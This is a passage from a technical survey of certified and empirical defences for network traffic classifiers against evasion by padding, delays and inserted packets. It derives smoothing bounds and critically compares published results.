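| 0.995 | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 0.999 | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The medians are at or just below the ceiling, so they depend almost entirely on $p$. Extra sampling doesn't help much. At $p = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, 114 unanimous copies are enough to certify six insertions, and no number of copies can certify a seventh.

### Removed and substituted packets

If the intruder removes $k$ packets instead, the original flow is the longer one. A copy of it loses those same $k$ packets with probability $p^k$, and then has the same distribution as a copy of the altered flow. At most a share $1-p_A$ of all copies of the original get a wrong label. In the worst case all of these errors fall among the copies that lost the $k$ packets, so

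$$\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong label}\mid\text{altered flow}) \le \frac{1-p_A}{p^k}.$$

This stays below one half as long as

$$k < \frac{\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)}}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the limit is 37.1, so the certificate covers 37 removals, which matches the published formula $\lfloor \log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\nu}/\log p \rfloor$. Removals are easier to certify than insertions because every possible copy of the altered flow was already a possible copy of the original. After an insertion, the base classifier can receive copies containing packets that were absent from the original vote.

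For most attacks on traffic, though, the smaller number is the relevant one. Padding, delays and dummy packets remove nothing from the flow. The password guesser needs all of its outgoing packets to deliver a login attempt, and it has no control over the server's replies. An intruder could merge two small packets into one, but that counts as a removal and a substitution.

The removal bound is useful on live traffic, where the operator has only the altered flow. Suppose 99% of that flow's copies are labeled "benign" at $p = 0.9$. Removing any 37 packets would leave the label unchanged, so the intruder can't have produced this flow by adding 37 or fewer dummies to one labeled "attack". Adding seven dummies might have flipped the label, but it could not have produced a 99% majority.

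Substitutions are as hard to certify as insertions. If the intruder inserts $i$ packets and substitutes $s$ others, the probability of "attack" is at least

$$p^i\,(p_A - 1 + p^s).$$

In the example, this allows six substitutions and no insertions, or three of each. An operator whose sequence stores time gaps can therefore certify only three dummy packets, not six, if each falls in a different gap. Padding a packet counts as one substitution whether it adds one byte or 960, so padding all 60 outgoing packets takes 60 edits. For this reason, Yan and colleagues combine deletion with additive noise.

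### What remains of a 100-packet flow

At $p = 0.9$, a copy of the password guesser's flow keeps about ten packets (usually between 4 and 16), with an average of six outgoing and four incoming. The base classifier can still use their sizes and the rough balance between the two directions, but little remains of the repeated pattern of three packets out and two back.

A simple inequality describes this trade-off. Let $n$ be the length of the flow and $m = n(1-p)$ the average number of packets that remain. Because $\ln(1/p) \ge 1-p$, the number of certified insertions $k$ satisfies

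$$k\,m \le n\ln 2 \approx 0.69\,n.$$

For a flow of 100 packets, certifying 20 insertions would leave an average of at most 3.5 packets per copy. Certifying against dummy packets amounting to 10% of the flow would leave an average of at most seven, however long the flow is. For programs, the median radius was only about 0.06% of the file's length, although a radius of 137 bytes can look large because programs are long.

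Short flows can also be harder to certify because some copies lose all their packets. At $p = 0.9$, this happens in 35% of copies of a ten-packet flow. The base classifier has to give all empty copies the same label. If that label is "benign", $p_A$ for a ten-packet attack can't exceed 0.65, which is enough to certify at most two insertions.

Flows are closer in length to texts than to programs. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) applied word-level random deletion to five text collections.

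| Collection and task | Average words | $p$ | Average words left | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, topic | 38 | 0.80 | 8 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 231 | 0.90 | 23 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin, spam | 228 | 0.90 | 23 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 0.90 | 27 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
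| SatNews, unreliable news | 385 | 0.95 | 19 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Spam detection worked almost as well with nine in ten words removed, but sentiment classification got worse, possibly because a single "not" can reverse the sentiment of a text. The password guesser's flow repeats itself 20 times, so it may be more like spam. A classifier would probably do worse on a flow whose label depends on one unusual exchange near the start.

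CERT-ED also extends the certificate to classifiers with several labels by using the probability of the second most likely label. If a website classifier gives the most likely label 45% and the second 20%, the bound above certifies no insertions, but the extended bound certifies two at $p = 0.9$.

### Getting more from each deletion

An intruder wants to turn "attack" into "benign" and gains little from the reverse, so the operator can raise an alert when far fewer than half of the copies are labeled "attack". With a threshold of 10%, the condition becomes $p^k p_A > 0.1$, and the number of certified insertions rises from 6 to 21 at $p = 0.9$. Even $p = 0.5$, which leaves about 50 packets, now certifies three insertions. The drawback is that a harmless flow causes a false alarm unless more than 90% of its copies look benign. In the RS-Del experiments, unequal thresholds raised the median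 radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes at $p = 0.995$ without reducing accuracy. Such a low threshold would be practical for traffic classifiers only if harmless flows rarely resemble attacks after most of their packets are deleted.

The operator can also delete a larger share of packets from long flows than from short ones. Keeping about ten packets means deleting 90% of a 100-packet flow but 99% of a 1,000-packet flow, where the guarantee can cover at most 68 insertions. But inserting packets lengthens the flow and so raises the deletion rate. The simple proof then fails, because a copy that has lost all the inserted packets has lost its other packets at the rate for the longer flow, not the rate for the original.

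*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) replaces that proof with a calculation that checks every combination of edits at each radius, using the deletion rate for the resulting length. It sets a minimum deletion rate for short inputs, which would otherwise have a certified radius of zero. On four text collections, its methods raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average over earlier methods and reduced clean accuracy by at most two points.

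### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping also compares sequences that have slipped out of step. It pairs their elements in order, lets one element pair with several neighbours, and looks for the pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total difference:

$$\mathrm{DTW}(x,x') = \min_{\pi}\sqrt{\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}(x_i-x'_j)^2}.$$

The three distances rank changes to the example flow very differently. The Euclidean column uses the first 100 packet sizes.

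| Change | Euclidean distance | Edit distance | Time warping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 500-byte dummy after the third packet | 1.28 | 1 | 0 |
| One 1,460-byte dummy in the same place | 1.53 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 1 byte of padding on every outgoing packet | 0.005 | 60 | 0.005 |
| 100 bytes of padding on every outgoing packet | 0.53 | 60 | 0.53 |

Edit distance counts the packets an attacker has inserted, deleted or altered, but ignores how much each one changed. Time warping measures the size of the changes, but repeating a value adds nothing to the distance. This suits traffic less well than sensor readings, where a slower machine may trace the same curve over a longer time, because an attack on a network can consist of repeated packets. If only packet sizes are compared, a burst of three identical packets is at distance zero from a flood of 3,000 of them.

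Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying Time Series*, give the first certificate for time warping distance. They tested it on fixed-length windows of data such as spacecraft telemetry and server load, not on network flows. Their method adds Gaussian noise to a window and takes a percentile of the resulting anomaly scores, by default the median, which yields a Euclidean radius $r$. They then work out how small the time warping distance from the window can be for a series outside the Euclidean ball of radius $r$.

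For this they use an envelope around the series. At each time step $i$, $\Delta_i$ is the largest difference between $x_i$ and any value within $w$ steps of it. Warping might absorb a change of up to $\Delta_i$ at no cost. With $R = \sqrt{\sum_i\Delta_i^2}$ and $M = \max_i\Delta_i$, the stated radius is

$$e = \sqrt{M^2+r^2-R^2}-M \quad\text{if } r>R, \qquad e=0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The formula appears to overstate the radius. Its derivation puts all the change beyond the envelope at one time step, but spreading that change over every step in proportion to $\Delta_i$ gives a smaller distance, $r-R$. For example, four time steps with $\Delta_i = 0.5$ give $R = 1$ and $M = 0.5$, so the formula gives 0.33 when $r = 1.2$. But a series that differs from the original by 0.6 at every step is at the edge of the Euclidean ball, and its Euclidean distance from the envelope is only 0.20.

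The share of test windows with a radius above zero, which ranged from 11% to almost 100% across the datasets and detectors, doesn't depend on this error. Liu and colleagues also report better detection under time warping attacks than with an ordinary Gaussian certificate. On one dataset, their F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.948, against 0.761 for the Gaussian certificate. The conversion to a time warping radius happens after the detector has chosen its label, so it can't explain the gain, which presumably comes from other parts of the method, such as the use of a percentile.

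The method would certify nothing for the password guesser's flow. With the default $w = 4$, every packet has a packet of the other size nearby, so each $\Delta_i$ is 300 bytes and $R$ is 2.05. The default settings of 1,000 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.5$ limit $r$ to 1.23, so the certified radius is zero under either formula.

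## Guarantees against padding, delay and inserted packets together

Gaussian certificates cover padding but not dummy packets, and the deletion bound for dummy packets holds only if every real packet keeps its size. If the password guesser adds 20 bytes to each outgoing packet and also sends one dummy packet, neither guarantee covers the altered flow.

### Why separate certificates do not add up

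The operator could smooth the same model twice, once with each kind of randomness, and raise an alert if either version outputs "attack". This gives no guarantee against the combined change, because neither version is certified against it.

Certifying the change in two steps doesn't work either. The deletion certificate would cover inserting a dummy packet. Padding the resulting flow would then need a padding certificate from the same smoothed classifier, and that certificate would have to hold for every dummy the intruder might have chosen.

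In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for filters that check images with captions. They assembled 400 memes in which the picture and caption are harmless separately but hateful together. A certificate for the picture assumes that the caption is fixed, and vice versa, so neither certificate covers an attacker who changes both.

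### CertTA

Yan and colleagues designed CertTA to certify traffic classifiers against padding, delay and dummy packets at once. Its smoothing mechanism accounts for all three changes when it generates the noisy copies of a flow, and the robustness region covers the same combination. The accompanying code archive, *USENIX Security'25 CertTA* (2025), contains one component that generates the copies and another that solves for the region.

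Yan and colleagues applied it to six of the models described earlier: kFP and Kitsune (flow statistics), Whisper and DFNet (packet sequences), and YaTC and TrafficFormer (raw bytes). They trained Kitsune and Whisper on labelled flows instead of only on normal traffic. The traffic came from CICDOH20, a collection of encrypted DNS lookups, and TIISSRC23, which was made for intrusion detection.

Yan and colleagues plot CertTA's certified accuracy against radius. They also compare CertTA with plain smoothing, BARS and RS-Del on clean traffic and on flows altered by Blanket, Amoeba and Prism. They report much stronger guarantees than any of these baselines and "very minimal performance reductions on clean traffic".

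Less noise preserves accuracy but shrinks the certified region, so the small loss of accuracy is impressive only if the region is large. The baselines are also weak comparisons for this test, since neither plain smoothing nor RS-Del was designed for an attacker who pads and inserts packets at the same time. Comparing CertTA with a basic joint certificate would show more clearly how much its own region adds.

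### A simple joint bound

Such a certificate takes only a few lines to derive and is not CertTA's theorem. It is a sufficient bound, so the label is safe whenever the condition holds and may also be safe when it doesn't.

Suppose the operator makes each copy by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every packet size and then deleting each packet with probability $p$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the base classifier labels a copy of the original flow "attack". The intruder pads the real packets by a vector of amounts $\delta$, with Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$, and inserts $k$ dummy packets of any size.

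1. A copy of the altered flow loses all $k$ dummies with probability $p^k$. What remains then has the same distribution as a copy of the padded flow without dummies.
2. For the padded flow, the random deletion can count as part of the base classifier. The Gaussian argument applies, and the probability of "attack" is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$.
3. In the worst case, every copy that still contains a dummy gets the label "benign".

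The smoothed label is therefore safe if

$$p^k\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) > \frac12.$$

The combined guarantee reduces to the ordinary Gaussian certificate when there are no dummy packets and to the deletion bound when there is no padding. The table shows how much padding it allows for $p = 0.9$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 100$ bytes.

| Dummy packets | Padding allowance (Euclidean) | The same, spread over 60 outgoing packets |
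|---|---|---|
| 0 | 233 bytes | 30 bytes each |
| 2 | 203 bytes | 26 bytes each |
| 4 | 161 bytes | 21 bytes each |
| 6 | 76 bytes | 10 bytes each |
| 7 | none | none |

The first few dummy packets shrink the guarantee only slightly, but the sixth shrinks it more than the first three together. In the running example, the padding of 100 bytes per outgoing packet has a Euclidean length of 775 bytes, which is still far outside the guarantee. To cover this padding along with two dummies, the operator would need a $\sigma$ of about 380 bytes, more than the 300-byte difference between the intruder's packets and the server's, and the base classifier would still have to classify 99% of the copies correctly.

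The table also shows why the operator can't assume that the separate limits hold when an intruder combines padding with dummy packets. Suppose a base classifier outputs "benign" whenever a dummy survives and otherwise has the worst possible linear decision boundary. "Attack" keeps 63% of the votes against 200 bytes of padding alone and 53% against six dummies alone. Against both together, it gets 33%, so the intruder evades detection without exceeding either limit.

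### Applying the bound to different inputs

The proof holds for any model if the operator alters the packets first and then computes the model's input from them. Calculating statistics or arranging bytes in a matrix then counts as part of the base classifier. This also avoids TA-RS's difficulty with rates and averages, because each copy's statistics are calculated from its own packets.

The bound can still be far too conservative for a particular input. For DFNet, which uses only packet directions, the operator can drop the size noise and use the deletion bound alone. A model that reads the first five packets of a flow would receive the first five packets that survive deletion. At $p = 0.9$, these come on average from the first 50 packets of the original flow, which in this example cover ten login attempts instead of one.

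Models that read raw bytes face a further problem because an attacker can choose the contents of padding as well as its length. Noise on packet sizes does not protect against padding bytes chosen to mislead the model, or against rewritten header fields. The operator could blank out the bytes an attacker can choose, but then the model cannot use them. If they are left in, each packet with altered bytes counts as a substitution, and the deletion certificate covers at most six substitutions at $p = 0.9$.

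### Timestamps or gaps

Delay fits into the same bound if the operator also adds noise to the times. With standard deviations $\sigma_s$ for sizes and $\sigma_t$ for times, the term $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\|\delta_s\|_2^2}{\sigma_s^2}+\frac{\|\delta_t\|_2^2}{\sigma_t^2}}.$$

The size of $\|\delta_t\|_2$ depends on how the operator records time. As with edit distance, a dummy packet increases it more when the operator records gaps between packets, and a delay increases it more when the operator records arrival times. Random deletion doesn't solve the problem with gaps, because the next real packet keeps its shortened gap even in copies where the dummy has been deleted.

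A third convention largely avoids both problems. The operator stores arrival times, deletes packets at random, then calculates the gaps between the remaining packets and adds noise to those gaps. Deleting a dummy now restores the original gap exactly. The proof has to apply the Gaussian argument to each pattern of deletions separately, but averaging over the patterns can't weaken the bound, because $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q)-c)$ is convex in $q$ for any fixed $c\geq0$.

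The table gives $\|\delta_t\|_2$ for the password guesser's flow, whose packets are 20 ms apart. The last row is for the case where the flow contains a long pause.

| Change | Gaps | Arrival times | Gaps calculated after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms delay before packet 51, later packets wait | 30 ms | 212 ms | at most 30 ms |
| 30 ms delay before packets 6, 16, 26 … 96 | 95 ms | 1,736 ms | at most 300 ms |
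| One packet 10 ms late, the rest on time | 14 ms | 10 ms | at most 14 ms |
| One dummy in a 20 ms gap | up to 20 ms | 0 | 0 |
| One dummy in a 5-second pause | up to 5,000 ms | 0 | 0 |

The third convention has its own drawback when there are many delays. If the packets between two delays disappear, both delays fall into the same gap and add up. In the second row, the worst case is 300 ms, which occurs when the only remaining packets are near the two ends of the flow.

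Suppose the intruder adds 20 bytes to every outgoing packet, sends two dummies and delays packet 51 by 30 ms. With $\sigma_s = 100$ bytes and $\sigma_t = 50$ ms, the timing change can be up to about 65 ms once the padding and dummies are accounted for. The change is at most 41 ms with gaps and 30 ms with gaps calculated after deletion, so either certificate covers the altered flow. With arrival times, the change is 212 ms, so the certificate does not cover the flow.

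Gaps are therefore a reasonable choice for a steady exchange like this one. In traffic with long pauses, such as a person browsing, a single dummy packet at the end of a pause could use up the whole allowance, so it is safer to calculate the gaps after deletion.

### Using the fact that attackers mostly add

The region in the simple bound includes changes that attackers rarely make, such as shortening packets, so leaving them out might allow a larger region.

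With Gaussian noise, forbidding decreases in packet size doesn't extend the limit for increases. For any particular padding, the worst base classifier has a boundary perpendicular to that change, and it reaches the bound whether the sizes rise or fall. The restriction only removes half of the possible values for each packet from the region.

Changing the noise can help. Suppose the operator adds exponential noise, which is never negative, with mean $b$. Shifting a flow upward by a total of $T$ bytes then raises the density of any copy by a factor of at most $e^{T/b}$, so the share of wrong labels grows by at most the same factor. Together with deletion, the condition becomes

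$$p^k\big(1-e^{T/b}(1-p_A)\big) > \frac12.$$

Setting $b = 100$ bytes gives the same standard deviation as before. With two dummies, the total padding can then reach 364 bytes. This exceeds the Gaussian allowance of 203 bytes if the intruder pads a single packet, but spread over 60 packets it comes to only 6 bytes each, compared with 26 for Gaussian noise. Most evasion attacks pad many packets, so Gaussian noise will usually be the better choice.

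The direction of the change matters more for dummies. The removal bound, which lets the operator reason backwards from the flow that arrives, can be extended to padding. Suppose a share $p_A$ of the received flow's copies are labelled "benign". By the removal bound, at most a share $(1-p_A)/p^k$ would be labelled "attack" without the $k$ dummies. The Gaussian argument then covers padding of up to

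$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1-p_A}{p^k}\right).$$

With the same settings as before, this allows 225 bytes with two dummies, 208 with six and 139 with 20. If 99% of a received flow's copies are classified as benign, the flow can't be an "attack" flow disguised with 20 dummies and 17 bytes of padding on each of 60 packets. When computed from the original flow, the joint bound certified nothing beyond six dummies.

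*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) finds a similar benefit for changes to training data. It treats each combination of added and removed training examples as a separate case and certifies the worst one. It proves that the resulting guarantee is at least as strong as one that treats all the changes as a single symmetrical set, and in its example with 100 changes, the guarantee was strictly stronger. However, the method requires a separate calculation for every combination.

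Some attackers restrict themselves even further. *NetGuise* (2026) evades classifiers that decide early in a flow, using only padding and delay, and preserves the direction, order and number of packets. Against such an attacker, random deletion needlessly discards information, and Gaussian noise on packet sizes and the gaps between packets is enough. But the operator would have to be sure that the intruder won't insert any dummy packets.

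### Different deletion rates for different packets

Other fields have developed certificates for inputs with several parts, but none of the methods below was tested on traffic. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies models that combine inputs such as video and sound. Each copy of the input keeps a fixed number of randomly chosen elements from each part. If $\rho$ is the probability that a copy of the altered input contains none of the added elements, then with two labels the condition for additions reduces to $\rho\,p_A \ge \tfrac12$, which is the deletion bound in another form.

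Its main advantage is that each part can have its own sampling rate. In tests on road images with depth data, Wang and colleagues got better guarantees by keeping fewer elements from the part that the attacker could change more. A traffic classifier could apply this to the two directions of a flow. The password guesser can insert only outgoing packets, so the operator could delete 90% of the outgoing packets and keep all 40 of the server's replies. The guarantee would still cover six outgoing dummies, and the base classifier would receive about 46 packets instead of ten. The server must not respond to the dummies, because a reply or acknowledgement would be an inserted incoming packet, which the certificate wouldn't cover.

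In an emotion-recognition test with 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, MMCert certified more than 40% of inputs against an attacker who modifies eight video frames and eight audio frames. The baseline, which samples from video and audio together, certified none. When the attacker could change ten frames of each type, MMCert's certified accuracy was zero for modifications, above 40% for additions and above 60% for deletions.

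Both zeros result from the sample size. Wang and colleagues used 100 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, so even a unanimous vote can't prove a lead of more than 87 percentage points over the runner-up. Their formulas require a lead of about 92 points for the baseline at eight frames and 93 for MMCert at ten. No model could have met either condition, but a few hundred copies would have made certification possible in both cases. The ranking of modifications, additions and deletions matches the theory, but the size of the differences is little evidence about the methods themselves.

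### Composing the randomness

The paper on backdoor attacks offers a more general way to combine different kinds of randomness. It was written for an attacker who tampers with both the training data and the input, and its experiments use images. Its main tool comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random procedure's output can reveal about its input. For each $\varepsilon$, a function $\delta(\varepsilon)$ limits how far the outputs for two related inputs can differ, in the sense that every event $B$ satisfies

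$$\mathbb{P}(B\mid x) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{P}(B\mid x') + \delta(\varepsilon).$$

Here $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is a probability, unrelated to the padding $\delta$. If $B$ is the event that a copy gets the label "attack", rearranging gives a certificate:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{attack}\mid x') \ge \max_{\varepsilon}\; e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_A-\delta(\varepsilon)\big).$$

Standard software can combine these functions numerically for several independent sources of randomness. Random deletion is easy to include because, for $k$ inserted packets, $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is zero at $\varepsilon = k\ln(1/p)$, which recovers $p^k p_A$. Combining this with independent Gaussian noise gives exactly the simple joint bound. An operator gains nothing from the more complex method in this case, but could use it for noise that has no convenient formula.

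One of the paper's theorems also extends the bound to packets that an attacker replaces outright. It deals with training on separate portions of a dataset, some of which the attacker has altered. If the probability of choosing an unaltered portion becomes $p^s$, the probability that a copy loses all $s$ replaced packets, the theorem gives

$$p^s\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{1-p_A}{p^s}\Big)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) > \frac12.$$

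With the usual settings, the guarantee allows 52 bytes of padding on the other packets when six packets are replaced, compared with 76 when six are inserted. Replacement lowers the limit more because the replaced packets were part of the original vote, and the copies without them may have contained all the errors.

### An exact calculation

Delattre and colleagues' hybrid smoothing method finds the worst-case classifier under discrete and continuous changes together. With discrete noise alone, many noisy copies of the input have the same likelihood ratio, so the Neyman–Pearson argument requires splitting groups of tied copies. Adding continuous noise breaks the ties, and the resulting single ordering of all the copies gives the exact bound.

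In a test on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for images with text, smoothing only the image certified a budget of 3.99 for image changes, and smoothing only the text certified 3.26 for text changes. Neither method certified anything for the other input. Hybrid smoothing certified 3.76 for image changes and 3.07 for text changes, about 6% less in each case, but it also covers attacks that change both.

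An exact calculation of this kind would also improve the simple traffic bound, which treats every copy as containing all the padding, although a typical copy is missing nine in ten packets. If the intruder pads only one packet, the simple bound still stops at 233 bytes. But nine in ten copies don't contain that packet, so at least 89% of copies are still labelled "attack" however large it becomes.

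When all 60 outgoing packets are padded, about six of them remain in each copy. A single Neyman–Pearson calculation over the number of padded packets that remain and the Gaussian noise certifies 95 bytes of padding on every outgoing packet when there are no dummy packets. The simple bound certifies only 30 bytes from the same copies and votes, so most of the gap between it and the 100-byte example came from the looseness of its proof.

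Hybrid smoothing doesn't yet provide a certificate that applies directly to flows. In the LLaVA-Guard test, the attacker adds a short suffix to the text, whereas dummy packets can appear anywhere in a flow and change the time gaps around them. An operator would first have to derive the likelihood ratios for deletion and time noise separately.

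## Certified bounds compared with empirical defences

A certificate can understate how well a smoothed classifier resists attack. For example, the simple joint bound certified 30 bytes of padding per packet, while an exact calculation certified 95. A test with real attacks can overstate robustness, because a better attack might have done more damage. The two results can bracket the classifier's true robustness, but only if they describe the same classifier and the same set of changes.

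### The gap between a certificate and an attack

Let $S(x)$ be the set of flows an attacker may send in place of $x$, including $x$ itself. For a classifier $g$ and a fixed set of test flows, there are three ways to count successes:

- Certified accuracy counts a flow if $g$ labels it correctly and its robustness region contains all of $S(x)$.
- Worst-case accuracy counts a flow if $g$ gives the correct label to everything in $S(x)$.
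- Accuracy under an attack counts a flow if $g$ gives the correct label to the one member of $S(x)$ that the attack produced.

Any flow that meets one of these conditions also meets the next, so

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any given attack}.$$

Abstentions count as errors throughout, and the left-hand inequality can fail with the small probability $\alpha$ that the operator allows for sampling. The middle quantity is what matters for security, but it can rarely be computed, although Zaro's exact search over decision trees is an exception.

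Suppose an operator certifies 60 of 100 password-guessing flows, and an attack evades detection on 10. Worst-case accuracy is then between 60% and 90%. If a better proof certifies 85 flows from the same votes, the first bound was loose. If a better attack evades detection on 38, the first attack was weak and the certificate was nearly exact.

A bound can be loose because the proof assumes the worst possible base classifier, because the operator drew too few copies, or because the certified region's shape doesn't match the attacker's budget.

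If certified accuracy is 88% and accuracy under attack is 90%, worst-case accuracy must lie between them, so a small gap gives a close estimate of it even if the attack was crude. A large gap may come from a loose certified bound, a weak attack, or both.

### When two figures cannot be compared

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* reports accuracy under attack up to 30 percentage points above certified accuracy, which is consistent with the certificates. The accuracy under attack comes from a transfer attack, which designs altered flows to fool one model and then sends them to another. In this case the attack used projected gradient descent (PGD) to design flows that fool XGBoost, a set of decision trees. PGD repeatedly moves the features a short way in the direction that most increases a model's error, and pulls them back whenever they exceed the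 budget.

Almost any attack would have passed this check, because accuracy under an attack inside the certified set cannot fall below the certified accuracy, even if the attack sends the flows unchanged. Only a lower accuracy would have been informative, because it would have exposed a mistake in the proof or the code. PGD against XGBoost was also likely to be weak, because a decision tree's output changes in steps and has no direct gradient to follow, and a change that fools trees may not fool a language model.

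The size of the gap is also hard to interpret because accuracy under attack excluded the flows that the classifier had already got wrong, while certified accuracy included them. On CIC-IDS-2018, smoothed LLaMA3 labelled 82% of flows correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 69.4% at the radius needed for the attacker's budget. If an attack caused it to mislabel a tenth of the flows it had got right, its accuracy under attack would be reported as 90%, which is 21 points above the certified figure. Measured over all flows, its accuracy under attack would be 74%, and the gap would be only 4 points.

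The certified radius must also match the attack's budget. For example, the same classifier's certified accuracy of 76% at a radius of 0.05 is not a lower bound on its accuracy under an attack with Li's budget, which needs a radius of 0.187.

Huang and colleagues argue in *AdaptDel* that no single number can summarise certified accuracy, and they plot it against the radius. The ranking of two classifiers can depend on the radius. In the CIFAR-10 results, noise of 0.25 was better than noise of 0.50 at a radius of 0.25 but worse at 0.75.

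### Defences that rest on testing

Adversarial training, the most common empirical defence, trains the classifier on altered inputs. In its ideal form it solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ for its error. Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, so training replaces it with the result of a particular attack, usually PGD. The model learns to resist that attack at that budget. Whether it resists others is a matter for testing.

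Perturbation-aware training uses random changes to traffic instead of changes chosen by an attacker. In *A multimodal and perturbation-aware learning approach for robust traffic classification* (2026), Guarino, Bovenzi and colleagues simulated three ordinary network problems: varying delays, retransmitted packets, and monitoring points that miss part of the traffic. One version of their method adds altered flows to the training data with their original labels. Another uses contrastive learning, which teaches the model to represent two altered copies of a flow in similar ways. Across three public datasets, the training improved accuracy on both clean and altered traffic.

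Training with random delays is close to the noise-augmented training that smoothing relies on, but without the vote. It suits an operator who worries about congested links, but good results on random delays are weak evidence of robustness against an intruder who chooses delays to fool the classifier.

Other defences combine several models or try to recognise altered inputs. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, do both. Their system runs six classifiers, four of them based on decision trees, and computes a suspicion score from three signals:

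$$\text{score} = \alpha H + \beta D + \gamma A.$$

Here $H$ measures how uncertain the combined prediction is, $D$ how much the six models' predictions differ, and $A$ how far the flow lies from normal traffic. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from examples of known attacks. The system estimates which of two families an attack belongs to, then relies more on the models that performed best against that family.

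The main tests used flows from IDS2018, each described by 77 standardised features. The adversarially trained ensemble was fitted to an equal mix of clean flows and flows altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), which changed each feature by at most 0.02. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step version of PGD.

| Traffic | Plain ensemble | Adversarially trained ensemble | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
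| Clean | 98.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| FGSM, up to 0.02 per feature | 95.9% | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| PGD, up to 0.02 per feature | 95.9% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| PGD, Euclidean distance up to 0.02 | 82.6% | 84.1% | 79.4% |
| Random noise of about 0.05 per feature | 54.5% | 53.4% | 83.8% |
| Every feature shifted by 0.05 | 49.1% | 48.9% | 55.2% |
| Adaptive attack from a random search | 97.9% | – | 96.1% |
| Adaptive attack from an FGSM start | 95.8% | – | 94.4% |

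The last two rows are the most relevant to security, because those attacks were designed with full knowledge of AMDS to cause a wrong label while keeping the suspicion score low. AMDS kept 94.4% accuracy under the stronger attack, but the plain ensemble, which has no special defence, kept 95.8%. Neither attack lowered the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the attack's goals may conflict, though a poor search could also explain the result. They acknowledge that testing two attacks doesn't provide a guarantee.

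The two PGD rows are clearer evidence of weak attacks. A change with a Euclidean length of at most 0.02 can't alter any single feature by more than 0.02, so the per-feature attacker can make every change the Euclidean attacker can. Worst-case accuracy under the per-feature budget therefore can't be higher than under the Euclidean one. But the plain ensemble's measured accuracy was 95.9% under the per-feature attack and 82.6% under the Euclidean attack. The per-feature attack evidently missed many changes that would have worked, and the 95.9% is far above the worst case.

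The detector's results are also puzzling. Olukola and Rahimi set its threshold to flag 10% of clean flows in the validation data, yet it flagged only 3.1% of flows from the stronger adaptive attack and 2.4% of those from FGSM. They also report an AUC of 0.943 for FGSM, meaning that a randomly chosen altered flow has a 94.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that flags 2.4% of altered flows can reach that AUC only if it flags fewer than 6% of clean ones, not the intended 10%. The threshold may have flagged fewer clean flows in the test data, or the AUC and the flag rate may come from different versions of the score.

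AMDS did much better than the other ensembles against random noise. But its weights came from examples of the same attack types, so this result is little evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar types. On a second dataset, UNSW-NB15, AMDS scored 52.7% overall, compared with 52.9% for the ensemble without it.

Adversarial training did not help against the shift of 0.05, as expected, since the shift is two and a half times the training budget. The shift has a Euclidean length of $0.05\sqrt{77}\approx0.44$. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 200 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.46, so a certificate could barely cover this shift and every other change of the same length.

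A harder test lets the attacker respond to the defence. In the *NetGuise* experiments, a censor retrained its classifier on altered traffic and the attacker then retrained in turn, for four rounds. The attacker could still disguise 43.5% of blocked flows as a permitted application of its choice, compared with 17.8% for the best earlier attack.

That attacker, though, had the unusual advantages of shaping traffic in both directions and knowing all of the first 30 packets before altering any of them. When it had to commit to each packet before the next one arrived, its average success rate before any retraining fell from 82.0% to 33.2% on one dataset and from 81.8% to 5.6% on another. The censor also did substantially better when it observed more packets or relied less on features that the attacker could set directly, and neither measure needs a proof.

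### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

Researchers have also attacked classifiers with certificates. In tests of MARS, Huang and colleagues attacked ACID with altered botnet flows. They used PGD with two kinds of budget, and EAD, which keeps the sum of all changes small.

| Attack and budget | Gain of MARS over no defence | Gain of MARS over BARS |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, Euclidean distance up to 1.0 | 13.79% | 1.7% |
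| PGD, up to 0.2 per feature | 33.94% | 7.17% |
| EAD, total change up to 1.0 | 10.01% | 10.11% |

The figures are gains in accuracy under attack. In the EAD row, MARS gained slightly more over BARS than over the undefended model, so BARS must have been slightly less accurate than the undefended model.

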